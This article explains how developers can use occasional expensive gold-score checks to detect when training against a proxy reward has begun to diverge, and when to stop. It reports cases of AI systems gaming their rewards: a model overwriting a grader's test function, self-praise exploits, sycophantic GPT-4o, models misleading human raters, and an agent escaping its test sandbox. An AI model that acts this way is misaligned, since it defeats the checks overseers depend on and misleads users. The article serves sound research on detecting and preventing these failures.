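# Using sparse, expensive ground-truth checks to decide when to stop training against a proxy

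## What a ground-truth check during training is for

Training against a proxy means improving a machine-learning model on a score that is easy to compute but only approximates what its developers want. They use a proxy because what they want, such as an answer that a knowledgeable reader would judge good or a robot that stays on its feet, is too expensive to measure at every training step. The proxy score and real quality usually rise together at first, but past some point the proxy score often keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer who watches only the proxy score will then keep training without improving the model, or while making it worse. One safeguard is to measure real quality a few times during the run and stop when it no longer improves.

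The *proxy* is the easily computed score that training maximises. The *gold score* is the expensive measurement that the developer treats as the model's true quality. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model, saved at a given training step, that the developer can return to, and a *check* is one measurement of a checkpoint's gold score. *Divergence* occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, and its *onset* is the training step at which this begins.

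### A chatbot and a robot

Chatbot developers adjust a language model, a program that generates text, through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company gives the model prompts, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. People could rate the responses, but a training run needs far more ratings than a developer can afford to buy. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human comparisons and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model's output is the proxy, and human raters' judgement is the gold score.

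The terms "proxy" and "gold" come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to use human raters, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the *gold reward model*. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels and optimised language models against them. As optimisation went on, the gold reward model's scores for the language models first rose and then fell.

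In robotics the proxy is often a simulator. Training a controller, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, is easier in simulation than on the robot, where experiments take time, need experts and wear out equipment (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*). But no simulator matches the physics exactly. If an error in the simulator makes a strange movement look effective, training will favour that movement, which may fail on the real robot or break it. The proxy is the simulated return (the total reward that the controller collects), and the gold score is performance on hardware. Similarly, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few real trials as gold-standard labels and many simulated trials as predictions of them.

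### Why the proxy curve cannot show divergence

Put both scores on one scale and write the proxy at training step *t* as

P(t) = G(t) + E(t)

where G is the gold score and E, the *proxy-gold gap*, is the amount by which the proxy overrates the model. Suppose P rises by 0.3 over a hundred steps. G may have risen by 0.3 while E stayed put, or G may have fallen by 0.2 while E grew by 0.5. The training log records only P, so it fits both histories equally well.

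*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, describes a search agent whose training reward held at 0.50, a level its developers found comfortable, while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is a single run, but it shows that a steady reward can hide a large drop in accuracy.

Holding back some data, the standard defence against overfitting, does not help much against over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes the two in *Lecture 9* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so testing it on fresh examples of the same task reveals the problem. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy even on fresh examples, and the fault lies in what the proxy measures.

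Part of a simulator's error does leave a trace that one can find without a real robot. Muratore and colleagues train a controller on *n* simulators whose masses, friction and other settings they draw at random. Let J(θ) be the expected return of controller θ over all possible settings, and Jₙ(θ) its average return over the *n* settings drawn. Then

E[ max Jₙ(θ) ] ≥ max J(θ)

where E[ ] here means the average over random draws and each maximum runs over all controllers. The inequality holds because the best controller for a finite sample owes some of its score to features peculiar to that sample. The simulated score of the winner is therefore too high on average, even when the errors in the settings have no systematic direction. Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a trained controller falls short of the best one for a sample of simulators, and stop training once the estimate is small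 enough. They used no real-world data in training, and the resulting controllers worked on two laboratory balancing devices. But the method assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. An error common to all of them raises every simulated score alike, and no comparison among simulators will turn it up.

Testing a proxy's accuracy may not be enough to show that it can be trusted for training. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied neural networks that predict the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained controllers inside these simulators and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model. All 18 simulators fine-tuned on data from the physics model predicted motion better than the original simulator, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed. The study covers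 one robot with one gait on flat ground, with no hardware tests, and its planned tests of which accuracy measure best ranks simulators were inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason to measure the controller itself, since that is what the developer will use.

The training loss, which the learning algorithm reduces at each step, is no better a guide. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that for real robots neither training nor test loss indicates whether a controller will succeed. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two stopping rules on simulated runs, some diverging and some healthy. Stopping a run when its loss levelled off caught 38% of the diverging runs but also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two consecutive declines in a downstream evaluation caught 99% of the diverging runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues designed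 the simulated curves, with the loss levelling off at about the same point in both kinds of run, so these rates illustrate the argument more than they show how the rules would perform in real training.

### An example run

For example, a developer plans to train a language model against a reward model and can pay people to rate the language model's outputs during training.

| Quantity | Value in the example run |
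|---|---|
| Planned length | 1,000 training steps |
| Price of training | $500 per step |
| Price of one human rating | $5 |
| Standard deviation of the gold score | 1 unit per rating |
| Expected best gain in gold score | 1 unit, around step 500 |
| Worth of one unit of gold score to the developer | $1 million |

The numbers are made up for illustration. The scale follows Gao and colleagues, who set the starting model's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gain of 1 unit therefore means that the best checkpoint's average score is one standard deviation above the starting model's.

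The whole run costs $500,000, half of it after the expected peak. One step costs as much as 100 ratings, so measurement looks cheap by comparison. A step is worth its cost only if it raises the gold score by at least 0.0005 units, or 0.05 units per hundred steps. The model gains an average of 0.2 units per hundred steps on the way to the peak, so early training is well worth its cost, but the last stretch before the peak may not be.

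### Three questions that call for different measurements

Developers run checks for at least three reasons, and a check that serves one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

*Has the gold score stopped rising?* If it has levelled off, further training doesn't make the model worse, but it wastes money. To find out, the developer must estimate the slope of the gold score from two or more recent checkpoints. In the example run, the slope that matters is 0.05 units per hundred steps, a twentieth of the spread of a single rating. Detecting a difference that small requires either a great many ratings or checkpoints that are far apart.

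*Has the gold score fallen?* The developer compares the newest checkpoint with a *reference checkpoint*, an earlier one that did well. A fall is a reason to stop even if compute is free. It is often easier to detect than a plateau because a continuing decline keeps widening the gap from the reference, so a check too small to detect it at step 550 may detect it at step 700.

One use of a ground-truth check during training is to find out whether the model has learned an exploit, which is a way of raising the proxy score without doing the task better. The average gold score is a poor way to detect one. Suppose that 5% of outputs in the example run contain an exploit, and that each of these scores 1 unit lower as a result. The average falls by only 0.05, which is half the random error in an average of 100 ratings. But a person who reads 60 outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit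 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), provided that they recognise it.

A more systematic method is to look for disagreements between the proxy and the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of criteria that a cheap judge model checks for each answer. In their example, a model satisfies "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge model, about 20 times as expensive, grade the same answers, and they recorded the share of criteria that the cheap judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. That share was about 40% in the last 200 steps of their main medical run. Unlike an average score, it can be broken down by criterion, which also gives the developer an idea of what to repair.

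Sometimes the gold score has the same blind spot as the proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI, the training had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and released the model. More ratings from the same users would hardly have helped, since they liked the model. Only a test aimed at flattery would have measured the fault directly, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one.

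### What checkpoints change

Saved checkpoints make it less expensive to detect divergence late. If divergence in the example run begins at step 500 and the developer notices at step 700, the *detection delay* is 200 steps, which wastes $100,000 of training. The final model is no worse, because the developer goes back to the checkpoint from step 500. Without that checkpoint, the developer would have to use the model from step 700 or train again from the start, and every tenth of a unit that the gold score had lost would cost another $100,000. The rule that Zhang and colleagues tested waits for two consecutive declines before it stops a run, which it can do because the best checkpoint is already saved.

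The developer still has to know which checkpoint to go back to. The proxy will generally favour the latest one, so this choice also requires gold measurements, including measurements of earlier checkpoints. It also depends on which quality the developer cares about. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 team, which built an open language model, released a checkpoint that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of others that did best on chat benchmarks graded by a language model.

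Going back to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo the harm a later version has already done. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users got the earlier version back, but they had already been talking to the flattering one for days. Training can also do harm before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped a run in which an agent had got out of its closed test environment and contacted an outside service. With robots, even the check is risky, because a controller that relies on a simulator's errors can damage the robot it is tested on. In such cases each step of delay risks harm on top of the $500 spent on computing, so the developer has reason to accept more false alarms in order to catch problems earlier.

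### Four choices

In a run like the example, the developer has to choose, among other things, the number of samples per check and the alarm rule, which sets how low a score must be to stop the run. Rating 100 samples costs $500 and leaves a random error of about 0.1 units, worth $100,000 on the example's scale. A looser alarm rule stops runs more readily and so causes more *false alarms*, in which the developer stops a run that had not diverged. If the model has gained 0.8 units by step 300 and a false alarm ends the run there, the developer saves the $100,000 that training to the peak would have cost but loses $200,000 worth of quality.

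The interval between checks limits how soon an alarm can come. With checks every 100 steps, even a perfect measurement may detect a problem almost 100 steps after it begins, when nearly $50,000 more has been spent on training. The last choice is the budget. Twenty checks of 400 ratings each would cost $40,000, or 8% of the cost of training. Whether the twentieth check is worth its $2,000 depends on whether its result could still change what the developer does.

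## Slow decline and sudden onset

How long a developer can go without a check depends on how fast the gold score falls once divergence begins. Experiments have shown two patterns. In the first, the gold score peaks and then falls over hundreds of steps, while the language model drifts away from the kind of text on which the proxy was accurate. In the second, the model finds an exploit, and a hundred steps later a large share of its outputs contain it. Detecting the problem late does little harm to the model in a slow decline but a lot after a sudden onset, so the developer needs some idea of which to expect before making other choices.

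### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

The most detailed measurements of slow decline come from Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

As they optimised a language model against each proxy, they measured progress by *KL distance* (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. To calculate it, one divides the trained model's probability for each output it writes by the starting model's probability for the same output, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. The distance is 0 if the two models are identical. At a distance of 4, the trained model is typically e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the starting model to produce the outputs it writes.

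Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of this distance, *d*. After reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The constant α governs the early rise, and β the bend that eventually brings the score down. One value of α served for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model could therefore take more optimisation before the gold score fell.

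The peak follows from setting the slope to zero:

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d\* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β ln d\* = β, and the best gain is R(d\*) = βd\*. Now let *x* be the distance travelled as a multiple of the distance at the peak, so that d = x d\*. Then

R(x d\*) = x d\*(α − β ln d\* − β ln x) = βd\* · x(1 − ln x)

and dividing by the best gain leaves

R(x d\*) / R(d\*) = x(1 − ln x)

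Both constants have dropped out, so every run that the formula fits loses the same share of its best gain for the same relative overshoot. A model that goes 20% past the peak (x = 1.2) keeps 98% of the best gain. At x = 1.5 it keeps 89%, at x = 2 it keeps 61%, and at x = e, about 2.7, it is no better than the starting model. Close to the peak, the lost share is roughly (x − 1)²/2, so doubling a small overshoot roughly quadruples the lost share.

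To use this during training, the developer needs to know how *d* relates to training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and *x* is the current step divided by the peak step. The example run, which peaks at 1 unit at step 500, would have 0.98 units at step 600, 0.89 at step 750 and 0.61 at step 1,000, the planned end. The lost 0.39 units are worth $390,000 to the developer, on top of the $250,000 spent on computing after the peak.

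This conversion fails if the developer adds a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. With a strong enough penalty, *d* levels off even as training continues. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score still depended only on the distance reached, so the penalty acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. A developer who uses a penalty should therefore track *d* itself, which requires the two models' probabilities but no human ratings.

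The curve also shows that, even when everything goes well, a developer who trains until the gold score peaks has trained too long, because the last steps cost more than they are worth. In the example run, a step pays for itself only if it adds at least 0.0005 units. The slope of the curve at step *t* is −ln(t/500)/500 units per step, which falls to 0.0005 when t/500 = e^(−0.25), at about step 389. By then the model has 97% of its best gain. The remaining 111 steps to the peak would add about 0.027 units, worth $27,000, and cost $55,000.

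### Why the gold score sinks gradually

A proxy can err in a harmless way. Suppose that its score is the gold score plus independent noise averaging zero, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of an output with proxy score *p* is then

E[gold | proxy = p] = μ + (p − μ) · V / (V + N)

where μ is the average gold score, V its variance and N the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. The proxy-gold gap keeps widening as training selects for lucky noise, yet the gold score never turns down. A widening gap is therefore no proof of divergence.

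Because their gold scores did turn down, Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise was not the only cause. They think the main cause is that optimisation moves the language model's outputs outside the range of text the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and it keeps favouring it even in answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Moving out of range takes many small updates, which fits the curve's gentle shape.

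### How far to trust the curve

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. They tested extrapolation by fitting the formula to the early part of each curve and comparing its predictions with the rest. They acknowledge that the formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but a variant with a finite slope there was much worse at predicting later scores. So the part of the curve around and after the peak, which matters for stopping, has better support than the part before it.

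The smooth curve also appears only after averaging over many prompts, so a check that reuses a few prompts may not show it. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer "A sponge" had a gold score of 0.48, while answers that the proxy preferred scored between −0.34 and 0.55, in no particular order.

*Best-of-n sampling*, another way of optimising against the same proxies, gave a different curve. The language model is unchanged and writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the answer that the proxy scores highest is used. The gold score followed the parabola R(d) = d(α − βd). The same algebra gives x(2 − x) as the share of the best gain that remains, which is 96% at x = 1.2, 75% at x = 1.5 and zero at x = 2. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, a stricter test than the reinforcement-learning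 formula passed. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect, so a safe distance found with one method can't be applied to the other.

The parabola matters because later work could not rule it out for training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that adjust a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes, between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven limits on the KL distance. The gold score was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The score rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted it with half the error of a parabola in the KL distance,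 but a parabola in *d*, the square root of that distance, fitted about as well as the formula.

If the example run followed a parabola with the same start and peak, it would fall to 0.75 units at step 750 instead of 0.89, and return to zero at step 1,000. A developer who plans around x(1 − ln x) is assuming the slower decline, though the data barely distinguish the two curves.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that decline can set in early. Under loose limits on the KL distance, their runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of decline almost at once, while the largest, trained with one of the three methods, showed little or none. These methods don't produce the usual kind of proxy score. They do produce a training loss and an accuracy on comparisons, but these had little relation to how well a model of a given size performed.

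More recent work deals with the height of the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in gold score cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score among responses, K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Up to a certain distance, then, moving further from the starting model can raise the gain. Beyond it the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and the ceiling is flat.

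The KL distance at which the ceiling flattens grows very slowly with the amount of data, M. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, which raises that distance by only ln 500, about 6.2. The best gold scores in their experiments grew as √(ln M), as the theory predicts, although ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, without training a language model, so their results don't show how fast the gold score falls in a real training run.

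A developer would struggle to predict the peak from such laws and skip the checks, because an error of δ in the ratio α/β multiplies the predicted peak distance d\* by e^δ. The curve is flat near its peak, however, so a moderate error in the stopping point loses little. Overestimating the ratio by 0.3 puts the stop 35% too far out and loses about 6% of the best gain. A developer who has fitted α and β on an earlier, similar run can use them to decide where checks are most useful, but new data or a new proxy will change the constants.

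Gao and colleagues also note that their results might not carry over to human raters because their gold reward model had the same architecture as the proxies, so the reward models may be correlated. They did not expect their language models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the laws may break down for models that can. The experiments on sudden onset show that an abrupt break doesn't require a very capable model, only an exploit that the model is able to use.

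### Sudden onset

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of abrupt failure, examined nine flawed reward functions for simulated control tasks such as managing traffic and adjusting restrictions in an epidemic. In five cases, more capable controllers did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues called these abrupt shifts *phase transitions*.

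In one example, a neural network controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks slowed the traffic a little and merged. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

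Pan and colleagues found these transitions by increasing the size of the network, so most of them don't show when a drop would occur within one training run. In the one experiment that varied the number of training steps, on an Atari game, the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then fell with longer training. The study still gives reason not to copy a stopping point from a small model to a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance, but they tried only those two sizes, and their proxies contained no planted exploit that only the larger model could reach.

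In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment, CHERRL, in which the experimenter knows the exploit in advance. One judge model scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects one irrelevant feature, such as the model praising its own answer. The language model, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum, which is the proxy. Because the two scores are recorded separately, Wang and colleagues could use the first judge's score as the gold score and track, step by step, how it diverged from the proxy.

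They ran two tasks, following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench), with four bonus features each. They placed onset at the first step where the proxy exceeded the gold score by a set margin and enough of the highest-scoring answers contained the feature. Because these thresholds are arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and reported the most frequent result and the range. The table's last column gives the points lost on a benchmark for the task compared with a model trained without the bonus.

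| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Benchmark points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 9.6 |
| VerInstruct | blessing phrases | none | | |
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 3.0 |
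| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 11.3 |
| HealthBench | three-part format | none | | |

Onset came between steps 68 and 478, and two of the eight settings never reached it. Wang and colleagues suspect the model would have needed more training to find those two features. In all but one of the runs with an onset, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps, while the gold score levelled off or fell. Self-praise appeared last on both tasks but did the most harm, so the time an exploit has had to spread is a poor predictor of the damage.

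The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct. When asked for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, against 95% or more for the other features. Going from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. An exploit that is hard for the model to carry out can thus spread almost as gradually as the decline in Gao and colleagues' runs.

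The timing of onset had a different explanation. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature occurred in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. On both tasks, the features associated with good answers took off earliest, presumably because training reinforced them along with everything else in those answers. This pattern comes from six runs of one small model, and the bonus was a constant that the researchers had added to an otherwise ordinary judge. Real judges have several biases at once, and those biases are less clear-cut.

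*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes experiments with no bonus for a stylistic feature, in which Qwen3-4B can cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. A function containing the tests grades the model's solution, but if the model's code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the grader's. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

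Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It learned the exploit in about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers passed only its own version of the tests, while a model trained with the loophole closed cheated in about 0%. Another 14% replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so a gold score based on the real tests gives them full marks despite the exploit. In some runs, plain cheating later replaced these correct answers, so the exploit had spread before its full effect on correctness appeared.

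### Why an exploit seems to come from nowhere

A simple model accounts for the abruptness. Let *q* be the share of outputs that contain the exploit, and suppose each training step multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by the same factor. This happens if the algorithm reweights outputs by an exponential of their reward and the exploit earns a fixed bonus. Growth from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111, while growth from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81, so the exploit takes slightly more steps to reach 10% of outputs than to go from there to 90%.

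During the first of these phases, the average gold score falls by only 0.1 units if each output with the exploit scores 1 unit lower. Actual training is noisier than this, and a model gets no reward for the exploit until it first produces it. When the process starts therefore depends partly on chance, which is one reason to expect onset at different steps in otherwise similar runs.

### The price of a late alarm

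Suppose that a slow decline in the example run follows x(1 − ln x) after the peak at step 500. In the sudden case, suppose instead that the share of outputs using an exploit rises by 40 percentage points every 100 steps, that each of those outputs scores 1 unit lower, and that the rest stay as good as before. The assumptions about the exploit are a rough guess based on the experiments with Qwen3-4B.

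| Detection delay | Training cost of the delay | Gold score lost, slow decline | Gold score lost, sudden onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | $25,000 | 0.005 units ($5,000) | 0.2 units ($200,000) |
| 100 steps | $50,000 | 0.02 units ($19,000) | 0.4 units ($400,000) |
| 200 steps | $100,000 | 0.07 units ($71,000) | 0.8 units ($800,000) |

In a slow decline, the developer loses more to wasted computing than to lower quality for at least the first 200 steps, even without an earlier checkpoint to return to. After a sudden onset, the loss from lower quality is eight times the loss from wasted computing. In both cases, returning to a checkpoint saved before the onset eliminates the losses in the last two columns. It does not undo harm the later model has already done, and a sudden onset leaves little time to prevent that harm.

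Choosing a checkpoint is also easier in a slow decline. Any checkpoint between steps 400 and 600 is within about 2% of the best, so the developer can save checkpoints infrequently and tolerate some error in choosing among them. With an exploit, a checkpoint's average score may look normal even though a few of its outputs already use the exploit. In the simple model above, a run restarted from a checkpoint with the exploit in 5% of outputs reaches 50% in less than half the time it takes from 0.1%. A developer who goes back therefore has to search the older checkpoints for the exploit itself.

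Whether to continue after an alarm also depends on the type of failure. A slow decline begins when the model has already gained nearly all it can from the proxy, so stopping loses almost nothing. An exploit can take off at step 100, when the example run would have reached 0.52 of its eventual 1 unit on Gao and colleagues' curve. Continuing to step 389 without the exploit would be worth about $450,000 and cost $145,000, so the developer would rather close the loophole and continue than keep the current model.

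The two patterns also favor opposite designs for a check. A hundred steps into a slow decline, the gold score has dropped by 0.02 units, a fifth of the random error in an average of 100 ratings, so the developer must collect many ratings or wait for a larger drop. With a sudden onset, the drop over the same stretch is four times that error, so a small check can detect it if it takes place in time. If checks are 200 steps apart, the problem could spread from a few outputs to most of them between one check and the next.

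Developers seldom know in advance which pattern they will get. The slow declines here came from learned reward models and from training on comparisons, where errors are spread over many features of the text. The sudden declines came from rewards with a single easy exploit, such as replacing a test or adding a feature that earns a fixed bonus. This suggests that sudden declines are likely wherever a fixed rule or a program awards part of the score. But in most studies of sudden onset, the researchers planted the exploit themselves, and a learned reward model may also have one that nobody has noticed.

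## Choosing what counts as ground truth

Until now the gold score has stood for the model's true quality. In practice it is a measurement with errors of its own, and those errors decide which kinds of divergence a check can detect. Write the gold score of the checkpoint at step *t* as

G(t) = Q(t) + B(t) + noise

where Q is the true quality, B is the *bias* (the average amount by which the measurement overrates the model) and the noise varies at random from sample to sample. Taking more samples reduces the noise but not the bias. The comparison with a reference checkpoint at step *r* then gives

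G(t) − G(r) = [Q(t) − Q(r)] + [B(t) − B(r)] + noise

Raters who are half a point too generous to every checkpoint still rank the checkpoints correctly, because a constant bias cancels out when checkpoints are compared. But a bias that grows during training can hide a fall in quality. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the example run loses 0.39 units of quality between steps 500 and 1,000. If the raters' bias grew by the same amount over those steps, their scores would stay level, and buying more ratings would not reveal the fall.

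Developers mostly use reward models, human raters, hidden tests, real hardware or high-fidelity simulators as ground truth. These differ widely in price, noise and how easily training can increase their bias.

### Gold reward models

A reward model's score is usually the easiest gold score to collect. Each score takes one pass of the model over an answer, so the developer can score thousands of outputs from every checkpoint without waiting for human raters. A reward model that outputs a number gives an answer the same score each time, so the remaining noise comes from the choice of prompts and the randomness in what the language model writes.

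The bias is harder to determine because a gold reward model, like the proxy, learns from a limited set of judgements and may make the same mistakes. In CHERRL the overlap is almost complete because the proxy includes the gold score. If the judge behind the gold score overrates an answer, both scores rise. Wang and colleagues describe the gold score only as an operational reference for quality.

Training the gold reward model on different data reduces its overlap with the proxy. Meta did this for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), which it developed in five rounds. In each round, it first compared candidate models by their scores from its latest reward models. To guard against drifting away from human preferences, it also scored them with a more general reward model trained on a variety of open-source datasets. Meta had seen no divergence by the time of publication and guessed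 that its repeated updates were helping to prevent it. The final model's win rate against ChatGPT was lower when GPT-4 judged than when Meta's own reward models did, though it still exceeded 60%. Meta acknowledged that its reward models might favour its own model.

Developers can check whether a reward model is trustworthy by comparing it with human judgments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that trained copies of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results through Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. Everything else was identical, so differences in the votes beyond chance came from the reward models. At the example run's price of $5 per rating, those votes would cost about $61,000. A developer who needs only a gold score can spend less by having people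 rate a few saved checkpoints from an earlier run and checking whether the reward model ranks them in the same order.

### Human raters

Each human rating takes minutes and costs dollars. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if not. They had ten minutes to judge a computer program and earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they had been. The example run's $5 is within this range.

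Raters also disagree. On the programs, two raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.63. If raters are interchangeable, about 37% of the variance in a single rating comes from the rater. Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, and got values between 0.37 and 0.55. Agreement was lowest when the two models being compared had similar win rates. A check during training compares two versions of the same model, so agreement is likely to be near the lower end.

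Meta reserved human evaluation for major versions, with three raters comparing models on each of about 4,000 prompts. That is about 12,000 judgements, or 600 hours of work at three minutes each. A training run on the largest model took 18 to 37 hours, based on 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop a run. It also compared successive versions at little extra cost. It already needed people to compare answers to collect training data for the next round, so it drew those answers from both the new model and the previous one.

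#### When raters become easier to fool

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can increase the raters' bias. In their reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), then had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. In their programming task, it had to solve a problem in Python. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers in both tasks, so they could compare the training reward, the raters' verdicts and the truth.

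In one study, researchers trained a language model on a reading task twice, once against a reward model that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and once against one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. On a programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a trial run had shown that raters relied on a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 raters with experience of reading tasks and 10 students with experience of Python judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training.

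| Task and training reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

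The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three settings. On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first one.

A stopping rule based on rater approval could fail if training makes raters approve more wrong outputs. Suppose half the outputs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones, for a gold score of 60.5%. If training raises approval of wrong outputs to 65%, the model could get every answer wrong and still score 65%. A rule that waits for approval to fall would not stop this run.

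But the reading task was a poor gold score even before training. Raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. To finish a whole passage in three minutes, they would have had to read more than 1,200 words per minute.

There is also a dispute over how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the passages in the reading task so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by sounding correct.

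Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that made it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They tried only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that several popular training frameworks cut texts in the same way, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check long documents.

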